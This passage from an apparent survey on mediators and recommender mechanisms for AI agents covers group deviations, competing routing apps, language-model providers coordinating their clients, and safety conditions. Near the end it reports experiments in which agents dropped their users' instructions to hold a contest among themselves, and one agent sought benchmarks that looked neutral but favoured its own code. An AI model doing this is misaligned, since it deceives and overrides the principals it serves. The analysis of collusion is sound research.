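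In some games, no recommendation can prevent this. Some pair receives at most 2 of the 3 units, however a mechanism divides them. If the two agents can pay each other, they could take all 3 and share the gain so that both are better off. Learning agents can make such payments without an explicit agreement, as the section on principals showed. The designer then has to limit payments, make it hard for agents to coordinate, or accept that some groups can gain.

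Even when protection is possible, checking for joint deviations takes much more work than checking for individual ones. In the smaller lane-changing game, checking each driver separately takes 240 simulations, checking every pair takes 26,880, and checking every group of three takes about 1.9 million.

The privacy guarantee from the section on recommender mechanisms also weakens for groups. One participant can change the probability of any pattern of advice to the others by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, but for $k$ participants acting together the limit is $e^{k\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon=0.05$, ten agents together could make a pattern up to 65% more likely, compared with about 5% for one agent.

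ReMBo also has no policies for the case where two agents stay out. Guresti and colleagues consider only deviations by one agent, so they prepare only for one agent staying out. If two firms left a mechanism together, their outcome would therefore depend on whatever the remaining agents' software happened to do.

Some joint deviations are beneficial. If a mechanism recommends hunting hare when both players would prefer to hunt stag together, they should be free to hunt stag. A designer therefore needs to know both whether the members of a deviating group gain and who loses. She should also treat agents with the same owner as one participant, since that owner can change all their policies at once.

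### Rival recommenders on the same roads

Drivers on the same roads may follow different navigation apps, so one app's advice affects another's users. Wang and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games*, model each app as a mediator that minimises its own users' total travel time. Users can't switch apps, and they follow the advice unless another route would save them more than a tolerance $\epsilon$ on average. In a *fragmented obedient equilibrium*, every mediator's users follow its advice, and no mediator could reduce its own users' total travel time with different advice that they would also follow.

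Their example has two main routes between the same two places. Each has a narrow road, where the delay equals the share of all drivers using it, and a wide road with a fixed delay of 0.75. A shortcut with no delay of its own connects the two narrow roads, creating a third route. Average delay is lowest when half the drivers take each main route and nobody uses the shortcut. Every trip then takes $0.5+0.75=1.25$. A single driver could switch to the shortcut and take $0.5+0.5=1$. But when all drivers choose for themselves, half use the shortcut, the narrow roads become congested, and every trip takes 1.5.

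Suppose drivers will follow any advice. A mediator that moves a few users onto the shortcut saves each of them 0.25, but they slow down everyone else on one of the narrow roads. The mediator counts only the delay to its own users, which is $0.5/K$ for each driver it moves when there are $K$ equally large mediators. With two mediators, this delay is 0.25 and cancels the saving. With four, it is only 0.125, so each mediator sends some of its users over the shortcut.

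| Mediators | Drivers using the shortcut | Average delay | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | None | 1.25 | 0% |
| Four | 20% | 1.32 | 5.6% |
| Eight | 33% | 1.39 | 11.1% |
| None | 50% | 1.50 | 20% |

When drivers tolerate a loss of only 0.05, the average delay is about 1.43 with one, two, four or eight mediators, because no mediator can keep enough drivers off the shortcut. Delays fall as drivers become more willing to follow advice, but with four or eight mediators they never reach the optimum. Wang and Anastasopoulos computed these results for one small network with equally large mediators, and they don't claim that more mediators always make traffic worse. Their model leaves out competition for users, which could push a mediator to offer each driver the fastest route.

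A single mediator works best on these roads because it serves every driver in the example and so accounts for every delay. A single recommender for competing landlords could raise rents, since it would serve every landlord without accounting for the cost to renters. Merging recommenders therefore helps when they harm each other's users, but can do damage when the harm falls on people who use none of them.

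### Many clients and few models

A language-model provider can coordinate its clients without running a formal mechanism, because it advises many people who deal with each other. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that each advise a fixed share of a large population. Clients meet at random to play a game and don't know which provider advises the others. They always follow their provider's instructions, and each provider maximises its clients' total payoff.

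If each provider advises clients in only one role, such as buyers but not sellers, the equilibrium outcomes of a one-shot game are the same as without providers. A provider that advises both sides may behave differently. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −2 each and two defectors get −4 each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets −5 and the defector gets 0. Suppose one provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and another advises the remaining 10%. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so it tells them to cooperate, while the small provider tells its clients to defect.

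The large provider's clients then average −2.3 and the small provider's average −0.4, both better than the −4 they would get if everyone defected. But if a single client of the large provider disobeyed and defected, it would also average −0.4, a gain of 1.9. The advice is good for the population but fails the obedience condition, so it works only if clients don't question it or can't disobey. Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that full compliance is a strong assumption, though they cite studies in which people often followed AI advice even against their own judgment.

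A client can't judge a provider's advice from the provider's market share without knowing the game. In a game where the majority choice wins, the larger of two providers does better for its clients. In another game, a provider that advises 40% of the roles earns 12.25 per client, compared with about 10 for one with 50% and nothing for one with 10%.

Repeated play allows many more outcomes. Shaki and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient providers can sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives each provider more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. It is hard to know whom to punish, however, because providers see what clients did but not who advised them. If three providers all advise some sellers and 1% too many sellers cut their prices, any of the three might be responsible.

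In this solution, the providers take turns under review. At random moments, the provider under review gives all its clients in each role the same instruction. If another provider is deviating often enough to matter, one of its deviations will probably coincide with one of these tests. The combined change is then larger than the provider under review could have caused alone, which clears it, and the review moves to the next provider. If too many periods are unusual and none of them clears the provider under review, the other providers punish it for a fixed time.

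The theorem requires only that the providers do well enough, so it could support harmful outcomes, such as a cartel, as well as good ones. It also holds for any distribution of clients, so stopping providers from advising both sides of a deal wouldn't prevent coordination in repeated play. However, the providers need to know each other's market shares and follow an elaborate plan, and Shaki and colleagues don't claim that any provider does this today.

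Agents that share a model can also make the same choices without planning to. In one experiment by Anthropic, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their copy of a shared program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other adopted the same strategy and all defected simultaneously, which lowered their total reward. In one run of another experiment, agents submitted 2.4 million job requests to a system with limited capacity, which accepted only 117. Anthropic expects more variety in practice because agents will have different instructions and histories.

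If a provider's update leads its model to ignore certain advice, every agent using that model may disobey at the same time. A test with one deviating agent would miss this failure, so testers should also make all the agents that share a model deviate together and measure the effect on everyone else. A designer could reduce the risk by using several different models, although models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

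### Mediating the choice of agents

A mediator could also step in earlier, when principals decide which agents to use. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat this choice as a game and argue that mediators should help shape it. In their main example, two principals each choose an expensive or a cheap model to bargain for them, and the second principal can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. In the only equilibrium, both principals choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. If both chose the expensive model and the second did not add the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23.

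If a platform bans the tool, both principals still choose cheap models, but their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second principal loses 0.05, so the ban fails the stronger test of voluntary participation unless the first principal pays the second at least 0.05. A payment of 0.10 would leave both better off than before the ban.

Advice works well in another of their examples, where two principals must choose whether their agents negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose ordinary language, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, these payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, each loses 2. In the equilibrium where they choose independently at random, their payoffs total about 1.83. A mediator can toss a coin and recommend the same format to both, which gives each of them 4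 on average, or 8 in total. Neither wants to disobey, because a mismatch would leave both worse off.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also discuss payments and control over what principals know. They consider the objections that markets may correct themselves and that a badly designed intervention could discourage innovation. They accept that some interactions don't need a mediator and call for ways to identify those that do. Mediation may also hurt outsiders, such as a company whose tool the platform bans, so they propose modelling such companies as additional players. In the bargaining example, if the tool's maker earned more than 0.67 from its use, counting that income would reverse the case for a ban.

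Modelling outsiders as players works when the designer knows who they are and can estimate what they would lose. It is harder when the outsiders are thousands of renters. It also doesn't give them any influence over the mediator, so someone has to make sure the designer gives their losses proper weight.

Agents sometimes create their own mechanism, which their principals may not have agreed to. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a performance contest, and the losers accepted the winner's language. This ended the conflict peacefully, but the losing agents had abandoned their users' instructions. In one run, the Rust agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. Principals should therefore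 decide in advance which mechanisms their agents may join and what those agents may give up.

### Conditions for following advice safely

*A Simple, Fast, and Safe Mediator for Congestion Management* (Ikegami, Okumura and Yoshikawa, 2020) describes a mediator as safe in the setting of one-shot games. For policies that run over many steps, a useful definition of safety has to cover participants, groups and outsiders separately. Let $U_i(\mathcal M)$ be participant $i$'s expected utility when everyone follows mechanism $\mathcal M$, and let $U_i^0$ be its expected utility without the mechanism. Let $W_j(\mathcal M)$ and $W_j^0$ be the same quantities for an outsider $j$.

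**For a participant**, following advice is safe if no combination of lying and disobeying gains it more than a small amount $\epsilon$, staying out gains it no more than $\epsilon$, and

$$U_i(\mathcal M)\ge U_i^0.$$

The participant also needs to know that the other agents will follow the policies used in these calculations. A threat can't support the mechanism if agents wouldn't carry it out, and a model update may invalidate earlier tests. The mechanism must prevent leaks if its incentives depend on private advice. A participant's own agent may also have unknown aims, in which case it may not follow the advice even when doing so would benefit the participant.

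To guard against groups, the designer first chooses the largest group size $k$ to consider. The mechanism is safe if no group of up to $k$ participants has a joint plan of reports and policies that gives every member a gain of more than $\epsilon$, counting any payments between them. Agents that share an owner or a model should count as one group, even if there are more than $k$ of them. If no recommendation can meet this condition, the designer should say which groups could gain and who would lose.

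**For outsiders**, the condition is

$$W_j(\mathcal M)\ge W_j^0\quad\text{for every outsider } j.$$

This is strict, since a mechanism that saves thousands of drivers an hour each would fail if it slightly increased traffic on one quiet street. A designer could instead compensate the residents, or let a public authority decide whether the benefit justifies the harm. She shouldn't simply add up gains and losses, because a large benefit to participants could hide serious harm to a few outsiders.

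Different people have to check these conditions. If the policies are public, a participant can look for its own best deviation, and the designer can use simulation to test for deviations by groups. But neither has much reason to measure harm to outsiders, and in a market the participants may profit from that harm. Someone independent, with access to data on prices or other effects, has to measure it. RealPage's monitor only has to ensure that the company complies with the judgment. To find out whether the software makes renters worse off, someone would also have to estimate what rents would be without it.
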